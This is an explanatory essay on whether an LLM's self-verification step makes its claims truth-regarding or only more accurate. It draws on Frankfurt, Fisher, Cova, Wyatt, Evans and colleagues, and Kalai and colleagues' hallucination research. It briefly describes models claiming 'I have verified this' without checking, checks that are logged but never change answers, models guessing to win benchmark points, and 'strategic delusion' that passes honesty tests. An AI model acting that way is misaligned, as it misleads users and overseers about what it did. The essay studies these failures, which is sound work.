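# Does a self-verification step make a language model's claims truth-regarding, or only more accurate?

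## What a self-verification step is and what is asked of it

A self-verification step is a check that a language model runs on its own draft answer, along with whatever is then done with the answer. The model may check alone, by answering the question again and comparing the two replies or by rereading its draft for mistakes. It may also use a search engine, a database or a calculator. Developers build these steps because they often catch errors, and by 2026 they had become a selling point. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7*, a product announcement from April 2026, says the model devises ways to verify its own outputs before reporting back. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* describes a coding feature that runs hundreds of agents in parallel and verifies their results before reporting to the user. A buyer might read either claim as a promise of honesty as well as fewer errors. Whether a check supports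 that promise depends on details that the word "verify" doesn't specify.

### How a model can answer without checking

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The model computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, the software picks one, and the process repeats with the longer text. Two stages of training shape those probabilities. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains to life scientists that pretraining fits the model to a very large body of existing text, including errors and outdated material, and that fine-tuning then pushes it towards helpful replies, with the side effect that it tends to agree with the user. The model predicts plausible text rather than looking up verified facts.

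Plausible statements are often true. The training text names the capital of France many times, so the most likely continuation is also correct. But the model produces an obscure person's date of birth in the same way, and just as fluently. Fluency comes from the regularities of language, which models learn thoroughly, so it doesn't show that anything checked the sentence against the facts.

A model may have some information about its own reliability. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which a model's internal activity, and its replies to plain questions, contained signals about whether a statement was accurate. But such a signal can exist inside the network without any procedure that uses it before the model answers.

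Before answering, many recent models write out their working in a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought. The trace often contains remarks such as "let me double-check that", which the model generates token by token, like the rest of its text. Such a remark may introduce a real recalculation that changes the result, or it may appear because text of this kind usually includes such a line.

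All of this concerns fact-seeking prompts, where the user wants a true answer. Someone who asks for a ghost story or ten possible bakery names doesn't need a truth check.

### One question through the five parts

A self-verification step has five parts: the draft, the check, the verdict, the use of the verdict and the report to the user. Kalai and colleagues document a failure that helps to tell these parts apart. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Suppose a self-verification step had checked the first answer before the user saw it.

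The draft is the model's answer before any check, in this case 3 July. The check is a procedure meant to find out whether the draft is true. One check that takes little compute is to ask the question again in a fresh session, which here yields 15 June. The verdict is the result of the check, which either passes the draft or flags it. Since a person has only one birthday, the two dates cannot both be right, and the check flags the draft.

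The verdict alone does not help the user. Any benefit depends on how the system uses it. The system can keep 3 July anyway, so the check has no effect. It can revise the answer to 15 June, which is also wrong, even though the verdict was correct. It can withhold the date and output that it does not know. Or it can give 3 July with a warning that the date is uncertain.

The report is whatever the system tells the user about the check. The system might say nothing, note that two attempts disagreed, or state that the date is confirmed. The report need not match what the system did. A program can run a check without mentioning it, and a model can write "I have verified this" without having run one.

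The check can also fail. When Kalai and colleagues asked the same model how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the word has only one. If the draft and the check had both answered 2, the false answer would have passed.

### What such a step does to accuracy

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested almost exactly this step on four leading models from the previous year, using the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA. Each model answered a question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two responses were consistent. It gave the first response as its answer if they were, and otherwise abstained. The figures below are calculated from the paper's scores, which were computed once with no penalty for errors and once with a one-point penalty for each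 error.

| Model | Right, % of questions (without → with step) | Wrong, % of questions (without → with step) | True, % of answers given (without → with step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 72 → 87 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 53 → 75 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 51 → 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 55 → 63 |

Whether the step raised accuracy depends on how accuracy is measured. Leaderboards usually divide the number of right answers by the number of questions, so "I don't know" counts as a miss. By that measure, the step made every model less accurate. In the plain sense, accuracy is the share of claims that are true. A withheld answer makes no claim, so by this measure every model improved, some by a great deal. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer they already have needs the plain measure.

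Model rankings show the same split between giving right answers and avoiding wrong ones. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* listed Claude Fable 5.1 first for right answers on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, with 67%. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest "hallucination rate", 1%. That rate is the share of the questions a model failed to get right that it answered wrongly instead of declining. The earlier Claude Fable 5 came first for recall and 15th for avoiding wrong answers, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* (2026). When a small model declines nearly everything it would get wrong, we can't tell from the score whether it checked its drafts or its training simply made refusal the likeliest output.

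### Being right and caring whether one is right

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt supplied the vocabulary for what such scores leave out. *On bullshit* (Frankfurt, 1988; first published in 1986) distinguishes the liar from the bullshitter. A liar has to think he knows the truth, because he designs his falsehood to lead people away from it. Like the honest speaker, he pays attention to the facts, but for the opposite purpose. The bullshitter says whatever suits him and hides that the truth or falsity of his statements is of no central interest to him. Frankfurt called bullshit "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are".

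One of his illustrations is an anecdote about Ludwig Wittgenstein. Fania Pascal, in a nursing home after an operation on her tonsils, told Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. He answered, disgusted, that she did not know what such a dog feels like. Pascal was not lying, since she did feel bad. The complaint, as Frankfurt reconstructs it, is that she offered a description of how things were while "not even trying" to get it right. (Frankfurt concedes that the reaction was absurd.)

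On Frankfurt's account, bullshit can be true, and it can be carefully made. He compares it with a counterfeit, which can match the genuine article in every detail and is defective only because of how it was made. Some of his clearest cases come from advertisers and political consultants, who use market research and opinion polls to get every word exactly right. A model can likewise review its draft three times for tone and persuasiveness without checking whether its claims are true.

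Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied Frankfurt's term "bullshit" to chatbots in 2024. In their abstract, reproduced in the Language Log post *ChatGPT is bullshit*, they argue that language models are in an important way indifferent to the truth of their outputs, and that "bullshit" describes the models' falsehoods better than "hallucination" does. A reader commented that the models, unlike bullshitters, have no motives. The post's author, the linguist Mark Liberman, agreed and suggested "bullshit by proxy" instead. The objection weakens a literal use of Frankfurt's account, because his bullshitter has an agenda and conceals it. It does less to weaken the underlying worry, which is about whether the procedure that issued a claim took account of whether the claim is true, and not about psychology. If it did, the claim is truth-regarding, though how much "taking account"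 requires is disputed.

### The question, and who needs the answer

Two students could each score eight out of ten on a history test, one by guessing with a good feel for what sounds right, and the other by looking everything up in a textbook with two misprints. You couldn't tell from their scores which one had guessed.

Kalai and colleagues explain why models guess by comparing them to students. An exam that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank rewards guessing, and most benchmarks grade models that way. They describe a Model A that signals its uncertainty correctly and an otherwise similar Model B that always guesses when unsure. Model B gets the higher score. In the 2026 paper, they report a similar case on SimpleQA, where OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, but slightly outscored GPT-5-mini, which often abstained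 and made far fewer errors. Frankfurt made a related observation about people, who he said produce bullshit whenever circumstances oblige them to talk about things they do not know.

If a self-verification step raises a model's accuracy, it is still unclear whether the model's claims have become truth-regarding. The gain may come from the check, which flags false drafts that the system then withholds or corrects. Or the written check may contribute nothing, and the gain may come from changes introduced with it. A longer reasoning trace gives the model more computation, and a cautious prompt may lead it to decline all obscure questions.

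The distinction makes little practical difference to a user who can test the answer, as a programmer can by running the code. A user who cannot test it has to rely on how the claim came about, as a patient relies on the laboratory having run the blood test. The wording of the answer is a poor guide to whether it is right. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, once in full and once with a key reference missing. The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but the wording scored only 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of right from wrong answers. The models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so more reasoning might give a better result.

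A model's accuracy on familiar questions is good evidence about its accuracy on a new one only if whatever made it accurate still works there. In the same experiment, the models got wrong 34.0% of the general questions they attempted and 57.4% of the specialist ones. This gap at most suggests that models do worse on unfamiliar questions. More than half of the specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, so the gap could reflect trickiness as well as unfamiliarity.

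Theory gives a clearer reason to expect a gap. Kalai and colleagues consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that can't be inferred from any pattern. They prove that a model fresh from pretraining, if its probabilities are well calibrated, will err at a rate of at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The proof builds on Alan Turing's estimate that if a fifth of the entries in a large sample appear only once, about a fifth of further draws will be entries the sample did not contain. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. National capitals occur many times, so the bound sets no minimum error rate for them, and models in fact rarely get them wrong. A perfect score on capitals is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on birthdays. A working check could reduce the difference by flagging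 invented dates.

Researchers disagree about what makes a model honest. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) record many definitions in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, and the philosophical debate about bullshit has added another. Three definitions bear on self-verification. Under a check-based definition, a claim is honest if the procedure that produced it first assessed whether it was true, however well or badly. Under an output-based definition, a model is honest if the information it gives people is accurate and does not mislead them about what is uncertain. Under a belief-based definition, a model is honest if it states only what it believes. Its beliefs are what it represents as true, as estimated from neutral questioning, answer probabilities or internal activity.

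## Defining honesty by the check performed

The check-based definition came out of a dispute about whether chatbots always produce bullshit. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue that they do. The philosopher Sarah Fisher, in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (2024), argues that it depends on whether anything assesses a claim before the user sees it. On Fisher's view, a self-verification step can therefore stop a chatbot's claims from being bullshit, while on Hicks and colleagues' view it makes no difference.

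### Indifference by design

Frankfurt doesn't always require his bullshitter to hide his indifference to the truth, so Hicks and colleagues divide bullshit into two kinds. They define bullshit as an utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. It is "hard" if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about his agenda, and "soft" if he doesn't. Humphries, in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, attributes the difference to the presence or absence of intentions. Fania Pascal's remark about the run-over dog was soft, because she wasn't trying to mislead Wittgenstein about her knowledge of dogs. A student who bluffs through a seminar without having done the reading produces hard bullshit, because he wants others to think he has done it.

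Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it has no intention to convey truths, which they count as indifference. If it does have intentions, they infer from its design, which is to continue a text in a likely way, that it aims to convince rather than to be accurate. Likely sentences are often true, so the system is more accurate than chance. But human bullshitters are often right too, and Hicks and colleagues point out that some truth helps make bullshit convincing. They also describe a setting called temperature, which controls how readily the software picks a word other than the most likely one. Raising it makes the text seem more creative and human, but also makes falsehoods more common.

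The argument that a system without intentions bullshits because it has no concern for truth applies to too many things. A rock has no concern for truth either, as Hicks and colleagues admit, but it isn't a bullshitter. A pocket calculator is a harder case because it answers questions but has no intention to convey truths. They reply that ChatGPT differs from a rock because it produces text that looks like a speaker's claims, and its function is to make those claims seem true. Their argument therefore depends largely on a view about function, as does their more tentative case for hard bullshit. If the system's function is to imitate a human speaker, and if such a function amounts to an intention, then the system is trying to pass for something with an agenda of its own. They accept that this step depends on controversial views about mind and meaning.

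Their conclusion applies to every output, including the true ones, and connecting the model to tools doesn't change it. They argue that a chatbot writes a database query the way it writes any other text, by estimating what such a query would look like, and then uses the response to make its own text more convincing. They cite Davis and Aaronson's 2023 tests of GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha, a program that does mathematical computation. The model often failed to put a problem in a form the program could accept. Those tests provide little evidence about how well current models use tools, but the argument doesn't depend on the failure rate, because on this account even a model that queried the database perfectly would have no concern for whether the result was true.

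### Fisher's replacement

Fisher agrees that chatbots resemble bullshitters, but she doubts that Frankfurt's account applies to them so easily. Indifference may itself be an attitude, and a mindless machine has no attitudes. Even if lacking an attitude is enough, as on Hicks and colleagues' weaker reading, she sees a further problem. Frankfurt's bullshitter is indifferent to the truth of what he says, and on the standard view, saying something requires the right intentions. Wind in the trees can make a noise like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet. If a language model has no intentions, it doesn't say anything either, so it can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says.

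Moberger (2020) gives a different reason for doubt by arguing that bullshit implies fault in someone who could respond to reasons but fails to. The ramblings of a person in acute psychosis are not bullshit, because that person is not at fault. Likewise, the output of a system that could never respond to reasons would not be bullshit.

Fisher keeps the part of Frankfurt's account that doesn't require a mind. She starts by noting that chatbots, like speakers and unlike the wind, produce outputs that serve as answers in a conversation. When a user asks for the capital of France, "The capital of France is Paris" serves as the answer, and developers designed the system to produce such outputs. Fisher therefore replaces "saying" with issuing propositional content (content that can be true or false) in response to a fact-seeking prompt, and "indifference" with the absence of a procedure. A model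 engages in "mindless bullshitting" when it issues such content "without having assessed that content for truth or falsity".

On this definition, an ordinary chatbot bullshits by default, since predicting the next word doesn't involve assessing the claim the words express. Even the sentence about Paris is bullshit if the model produced it that way. But developers can change the procedure, so bullshitting isn't a permanent feature of the technology. Bullshitting in this sense doesn't imply that the model is to blame. Fisher leaves open whether mindless bullshitting is a form of what people do or is only called "bullshitting" as a metaphor.

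In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond, although she knew of no such incident. ChatGPT replied that it happened in the summer of 1992 at "a local event or garden party", where Major stepped too close to a hidden edge and climbed out soaked and smiling while photographers took pictures. In November, it answered the same prompt by saying that there was no record of this and that she might be misremembering. It seemed to Fisher as if ChatGPT had begun to check its possible outputs.

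The two replies illustrate what a check could do, but they are weak evidence that one took place. OpenAI could have trained the model to challenge such questions, or the second reply may have differed because the software picks words partly at random. Fisher notes that other users still obtained false stories from the same or similar prompts, and her argument doesn't depend on what caused the change. The example does show a practical difficulty with any definition based on procedure, because users see only the output, and different procedures can produce the same output.

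### Early and late checks

Fisher describes checks that come before the model drafts an answer and checks that come after. In the second kind, the model writes freely, but the system holds the text back and compares it with existing online content. The system then removes claims that don't fit or marks them as doubtful, much as a person might add "I'm not sure, but". Other language models can make this comparison by searching reference texts for the claim, word for word or in paraphrase.

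An early check requires the system to recognise a fact-seeking prompt before it answers. It can then warn the user not to rely on it for facts, point to authoritative sources, or pass the question to other software. Fisher's example is the Wolfram Alpha plug-in for ChatGPT. If a user asks how far apart two cities are, ChatGPT reformulates the question and sends it to Wolfram Alpha, which translates it into a formal language and computes the distance from the cities' coordinates. ChatGPT then includes the result in its reply. Fisher thinks ChatGPT is no longer bullshitting when it does this. She reaches a similar conclusion about retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches outside documents, as long as the user receives the retrieved claim and not a freely generated one.

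Retrieval fits Fisher's definition less well than the late checks do, because a late check assesses a draft. A system that copies a sentence from a web page hasn't assessed whether the sentence is true. If the page is a parody, it presents the parody as fact. Fisher allows for retrieval separately in her conclusion, where she says a model stops bullshitting if something checks its output before release or if retrieved information replaces that output. Her definition mentions only assessment, so it covers retrieval only if choosing a source already counts as taking some account of truth.

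That may be enough for Fisher, who requires only "an attempt at verification" and treats how well it succeeds as a separate issue. The output need not be true, since sources are fallible and a person who repeats a false belief in good faith isn't a bullshitter. The sources need not be good, either. People who voice beliefs they formed on poor evidence aren't bullshitting, and she treats models the same way. She even imagines a model that assesses its drafts and releases only the ones it judges false, which would be something like lying but not bullshitting.

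Given these concessions, an accuracy score can't settle whether a self-verification step has made a model's claims truth-regarding in Fisher's sense. A model without any check can be right about nearly every national capital and still be bullshitting, and a model that checks its drafts against a bad encyclopedia can stop bullshitting while becoming less accurate. The concessions also mean that a developer could meet Fisher's standard with a check that doesn't help users. How easily a developer could do this depends on what counts as having assessed a claim.

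### A check that passes everything

Suppose a program stamps "verified" on every draft without reading it. It would stamp all the false birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai. On Fisher's account, the model is still bullshitting, because nothing has taken account of truth or falsity.

Suppose that a second model reads every draft, under an instruction to look for errors, and approves them all, including those that state a false birthday, because its training made approval the most likely output. The developer meant this as verification, so there is an attempt of a kind. Fisher's account is inconsistent about whether this check counts. Her second concession seems to let it count, since she sets aside how well a check tends towards truth. But just before giving her definition, she writes that what matters is whether information that would confirm or refute the content constrains what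 the model issues. A check that approves everything does not constrain what the model issues.

One repair would be to require a truth-sensitive check, meaning one that flags false drafts more often than true ones. This would rule out the model that approves everything and a program that flags drafts at random, but comparing drafts with a mediocre encyclopedia would normally qualify.

The repair would require Fisher to give up part of her second concession. A check against a website of invented birthdays would no longer count, because agreement with so bad a source is no sign of truth. But a person who sincerely trusted that website still wouldn't be a bullshitter, so her comparison with people fails here. We excuse the person because he believes what he read, but Fisher has deliberately left beliefs out of her definition, so any excuse for the model has to come from its procedure.

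### A verdict that nobody uses

A check can also work well without affecting what the system tells the user. Suppose the check flags 3 July as doubtful and the system gives the user that date anyway. The system still counts as honest under a literal reading of Fisher's definition, because an assessment took place before it made the claim. That is hard to accept, since a speechwriter who sends every draft to an excellent fact-checker but never reads the reports isn't paying attention to the truth.

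Fisher probably doesn't intend the literal reading. In all her examples, the system acts on the check by removing the text, marking it or replacing it. Her remark about information constraining the output also suggests a non-literal reading.

Fisher's imagined liar also satisfies her definition. A model that releases only what it judges false relies on its verdicts as heavily as an honest model does, because a different verdict would change its output. The system that ignores its verdicts would answer "3 July" whatever the check found, which is much closer to the indifference Frankfurt described. Clearing the liar of bullshitting makes sense only if the test is whether the verdict affects the output, but Fisher didn't write that condition into her definition. As it stands, a developer could satisfy the wording by logging checks that never changed an answer.

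### One predictor checking another

Fisher calls a chatbot's default output bullshit because next-word prediction estimates which words are likely and doesn't assess claims. But many self-verification steps are also next-word prediction. The model rereads its draft and writes "this is correct" or "this is wrong" the same way it wrote the draft. If the draft needed an assessment because prediction doesn't assess claims, the verdict seems to need one too, and so does each further verdict produced this way.

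Fisher writes that a model made to check its outputs against outside sources would no longer count as bullshitting. Her examples mostly involve such sources, though she doesn't claim that nothing else would do. An outside source doesn't stop the regress on its own, because something has to judge whether the source supports the draft. When a language model does the comparing, that judgement is another prediction. Hicks and colleagues raise the same difficulty about the queries that a model sends to a database. Taken strictly, the objection would disqualify nearly every check in which a language model plays a part, including the Wolfram Alpha plug-in, where ChatGPT has to reformulate the question.

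This is too strict, because it judges a procedure by its parts. No single switch in a calculator checks arithmetic, but the result on the display still depends on the right answer. Similarly, the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested in 2026 compared two answers from the same model, without any outside source, and removed a far larger share of GPT-5's wrong answers than of its right ones. So whether two predictions agreed was evidence of which drafts were true.

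Fisher's account allows such a check. She objects to *unconstrained* next-word generation, and here comparing the two answers constrains the model's output. She leaves open whether the knowledge a model has stored from training belongs to the "available information" that can confirm or refute a claim. Whether most checks without tools qualify depends on this. There is a good case for including stored knowledge, at least when the check is truth-sensitive. Someone who rechecks a remembered date before giving it is taking care to be right, even though he consults only his memory.

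### Function, and training as a check made in advance

Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that earlier replies to Hicks and colleagues answer their argument on its own terms only in part or not at all. He means Fisher's reply; Gunkel and Coghlan's, which defines bullshit by flaws in the output; and Tigard's (2025) *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, a guide to when it is a good idea to call bullshit on a chatbot. The complaint has some merit against Fisher. She changes the definition, and anyone who prefers the original can reply that attaching a search engine to a system without intentions doesn't give it any concern for truth. But the original definition is of little use for judging self-verification, because if a system without intentions is a soft bullshitter whatever it does, the label doesn't distinguish a claim that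 survived a careful check from one that nobody checked.

*ChatGPT is not bullshit* (Routledge, 2025) challenges the view that chatbots inherently disregard truth. Routledge observes that Frankfurt's bullshitter disregards the truth in pursuit of an ulterior motive. An actor rehearsing a script is indifferent to whether the lines are true, but he isn't bullshitting because he has no such motive. Routledge argues that chatbots have none either. He adds that a model can track truth indirectly, just as a compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field but still helps us find geographic north. For example, the most probable next word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also completes a true sentence. A reader commented under the article that a compass becomes erratic near the pole. The analogy holds there too, because likely text is a poor guide to rare facts such as birthdays.

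A chatbot's function depends partly on which theory of function is right, and Routledge's longer paper draws on competing theories. On Larry Wright's 1973 account, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there, as pumping blood explains why animals have hearts. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas connect an artefact's function with the plans in which people use it. Neither theory clearly supports the claim that chatbots function only to sound convincing. Many people use chatbots to find things out, and that use is relevant to their function on Houkes and Vermaas's account.

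On Wright's account, a model's function depends on why it produces its outputs, and pretraining is only part of the explanation. CSET's *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, calls next-word prediction an incomplete description of most models in use, because developers fine-tune them after pretraining. *ChatGPT is bullshit, my philosophical commentary*, an essay on a personal website, makes the more specific objection to Hicks and colleagues that developers now reward models directly for correct mathematics and code. Where they do, correctness helps explain the model's answers, and Wright's theory would make it part of the model's function. This doesn't automatically extend to biography or history. Sariyar (2026), in *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts*, still explains the usefulness of language models without reference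 to truth, by their ability to keep communication going with the continuations people expect.

Training that rewards true answers might seem to count as an assessment made in advance. Fisher describes the truths an unchecked model produces as apparently accidental by-products of its workings, but "accidental" is the wrong word for a model that developers have rewarded for being correct. Gunkel and Coghlan make a related point about models tuned for correctness. Wyatt (2026), in *Output first*, finds their case for an output-based definition compelling, but allows that a more sophisticated process-based definition might answer this point. Fisher's definition is a candidate if she can explain how training fits in.

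Fisher's wording suggests that training isn't enough, because she requires an assessment of "that content", which means the particular claim. A grader who marked a million sums during training didn't assess the one that a user types in today. Fisher doesn't discuss the borderline case where the same question and answer came up in training, so that a grader had already assessed the claim.

The difference matters most for arbitrary facts. Rewarding a model for getting some people's birthdays right can't teach it anyone else's. But it can teach the model to decline when unsure, which makes training and checking hard to separate. Suppose the network contains a signal that tends to be weaker for invented dates, and training has taught the model to answer "I don't know" when the signal is weak. The output for each question then depends on a signal that carries information about whether the draft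 is true. This looks like a verification procedure "built into the model", in Fisher's phrase, although no developer wrote it as a separate step and the user sees no sign of it. Alternatively, training may have taught the model to reject any question about a politician falling in a pond, whether or not the event took place. ChatGPT's second reply about John Major is compatible with both explanations.

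## Defining honesty by the quality of the output

A user who asked ChatGPT about John Major and the pond couldn't see how it produced either the invented garden party or the later correction. Under an output-based definition, the first answer was bad and the second was good, whether they came from a check, a habit from training or chance.

### The case for looking only at the output

Gunkel and Coghlan (2025) argue for such a definition against Hicks and colleagues. As Wyatt presents their argument, models that developers have tuned for correctness seem to track the truth, yet some of what they write is still bullshit. Indifference to truth can't explain this, so Gunkel and Coghlan explain it by flaws in the text: falsity, exaggeration, illogicality, "damning shallowness" and pseudo-profundity. They also think the comparison with human bullshitters treats models too much like people. A human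 bullshitter could care whether his statement is true, but it is highly contentious whether a model could care about anything.

They also object that Hicks and colleagues' definition counts every output as bullshit. Wyatt illustrates this with two requests. In one, a philosopher asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on deflationary theories of truth and gets five that don't exist. In the other, he asks Claude to review his draft paper as a hard-headed journal referee would, and the review identifies flaws he had missed. Most people would call only the list of articles bullshit.

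These arguments are weaker against Fisher, whose definition of bullshit mentions no attitudes and excludes claims that have been assessed. But she would distinguish the two cases differently. If Claude wrote the review without assessing what it said, the review is bullshit by her definition, even though it improved the paper.

### Bullshit that would pass a fact-check

Cova (2024) argues in *What's Wrong with Bullshit* that an output can be true and still be bullshit. In a cartoon he uses as an example, a restaurant customer orders "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence" and gets sardines in oil. The menu's writer chose the name to fit the dish, and an experienced diner could guess roughly what was coming. The writer probably asked the chef what he meant to cook and had the staff look for errors. The name is bullshit even though the writer took care to say something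 true. Cova makes the same point about a CV that turns two months of typing survey results into Excel into responsibility for "data management, integration and integrity".

Cova defines a claim as bullshit if it seems at first to contribute something interesting to an inquiry, but a minimally competent person who looked more closely would find that it contributes much less. Looking closely means working out what the claim says and seeking easily accessible information about whether it is true and non-trivial, or at least rests on reasonable evidence.

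A self-verification step that checked each claim in the menu would find nothing false. Similarly, a model could check every fact in its draft and still make a minor result sound important. A truth check therefore isn't enough to meet Cova's definition.

Cova also argues that the process behind a claim can't be what makes it bullshit. He imagines a man named John who trusts television documentaries and repeats what he hears in them. In one case John hears that homeopathy can cure cancer, and in another he hears that it doesn't work. He is equally uncritical both times, but only the claim about curing cancer strikes Cova as bullshit. Most people repeat most of what they know with no more inquiry than John, so a strict process-based definition would make most conversation bullshit.

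Fisher would reply that John isn't bullshitting in either case, because he repeats a belief in good faith. The two views are compatible, since Cova defines bullshitting separately from bullshit, and a person can pass on bullshit without bullshitting. Likewise, whether a language model's answer is good doesn't determine whether the model took account of the truth.

Wyatt proposes a simpler definition, under which an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. The restaurant customer wants to know what to order, and the grand name only misleads him. ChatGPT's list of articles doesn't help the philosopher find any articles, but Claude's review helps him improve his paper.

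Wyatt's definition is simple, but it doesn't separate honest mistakes from inventions, because neither helps the user. Suppose a model looks up a birthday in a good register, compares the entry with its draft and reports the date, but the register contains a misprint. The user is no better off than with an invented date, so both answers are bullshit on this definition. That may be an acceptable judgement of the answers, but it leaves out the care that went into one of them.

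### A standard that outsiders can apply

The practical argument for judging outputs is that people outside the company that built the model can do it. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) looked for rules that regulators or industry bodies could enforce. They call a system honest if it states only what it believes, and truthful if it never, or almost never, states falsehoods. Truthfulness in their sense depends only on what the system states, so a system can be truthful even if its claims are not truth-regarding.

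Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as the standard because an evaluator can compare a statement with the world without settling what it means for a software system to believe something. A developer could evade an honesty rule by building a system whose beliefs nobody can identify. Honesty is also hard to judge in large systems with many parts, which Evans and colleagues compare to a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something that other staff know to be false. We might say that the company has lied even though the spokesperson hasn't.

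They also worry about "strategic delusion." If training rewards a system for honesty and for making some profitable false claim, the system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the claim. It would then pass every honesty test while misleading its users. Under a truthfulness standard, the false claim counts against the system regardless of what it believes.

Evans and colleagues also want AI systems to be truthful in a broader sense, which includes being clear, admitting the limits of their knowledge and not using true statements to mislead. They leave this out of the proposed standard because it is too vague to enforce. The sardine example would therefore meet the standard. A system that never said anything would also meet it, so they want developers to pursue usefulness as well.

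### What the system could have known

No system can avoid every falsehood, and evaluators don't always know what is true. Evans and colleagues therefore set a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Evaluators judge whether a statement is likely to be false using everything known about the matter, including facts that emerged after the system made it. They judge whether the system was negligent using only the information it had or could easily have obtained, and what AI could understand at the time.

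One way to judge whether a claim is negligent is to compare it with what other systems would say in the same situation. Evans and colleagues imagine an AI salesperson that claims its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one kind, UVB. If nearly all comparable systems would say something more accurate about the hats, or say that they don't know, the claim was negligent. This test works badly when one product dominates a market, or when every seller has the same reason to exaggerate. In those cases, the evaluators might have to build their own comparison system.

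Evans and colleagues' standard for negligence is closer to asking what a competent professional would have noticed than to judging the particular system's procedure. They say that the system's reason for making the statement is irrelevant. Its weakness or haste shouldn't excuse it either, because companies could then avoid penalties by releasing systems that seem weak.

Self-verification affects the result indirectly, by changing which false statements count as negligent. Asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday a second time was enough to show that its first answer was doubtful. If comparable systems routinely compare answers this way, a system that doesn't and states the false date is negligent. As easy checks become more common, more false statements become negligent. But running a check doesn't by itself count in a system's favor. A system that checks its draft is still negligent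 if it misses an error that others would have caught, while one that never checks anything isn't negligent as long as what it says is true.

### The lucky guess

Suppose someone asks a model for an obscure person's birthday, and the model invents a date, 3 July, that happens to be right. The model has done what DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday, except that this date is correct. A random date would be right about once in 365 attempts. On Wyatt's definition the answer isn't bullshit, because it tells the user what they wanted to know. But the model took no more account of the truth than it would have if the date had been wrong.

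Evans and colleagues seem better able to handle this, because their standard covers statements that are *likely* to be false. As long as nobody knows the person's birthday, a confident invented date is a suspected falsehood. But they also suggest that evaluators could withdraw a penalty if the statement turns out to be true, for example if someone finds a birth certificate that confirms the guess.

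A better reply uses Wyatt's definition of bullshitting, by which an entity is bullshitting when it carries out a process that produces bullshit more often than not. Inventing birthdays is such a process. So the model was bullshitting when it gave the lucky answer, even though the answer itself isn't bullshit.

This reply depends on how we describe the process. A model that gets capitals right but invents birthdays is bullshitting if the process is "answering questions about birthdays", but perhaps not if it is "answering factual questions". The threshold is also lenient, since a model that invented four answers in ten wouldn't count as bullshitting. Still, Wyatt is right to look beyond the single answer, because a model that invents birthdays can get one right by luck, but its errors over a thousand birthdays will show that it is inventing them, provided that the scoring counts those errors.

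### Scoring what a model does when it doesn't know

Most tests in 2025 graded answers only as right or wrong, and so rewarded guessing. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under such grading, declining to answer is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, gave some, but declining could apparently score lower on its grading scale than a fair answer containing invented facts. Giving the model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive, because the grading still rewards guessing whenever the search fails.

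Their remedy is to put a confidence target, *t*, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 90%, an error costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it should decline. Kalai and colleagues want to add such targets to the established benchmarks, because one more specialised test of hallucination wouldn't outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

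*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, run by the firm Artificial Analysis. The test's overall index adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining (Artificial Analysis, 2025), which matches a confidence target of 50%. The firm's separate "hallucination rate" roughly measures how often a model guesses, although some wrong answers may be misinformation from the training text that the model repeats with high confidence.

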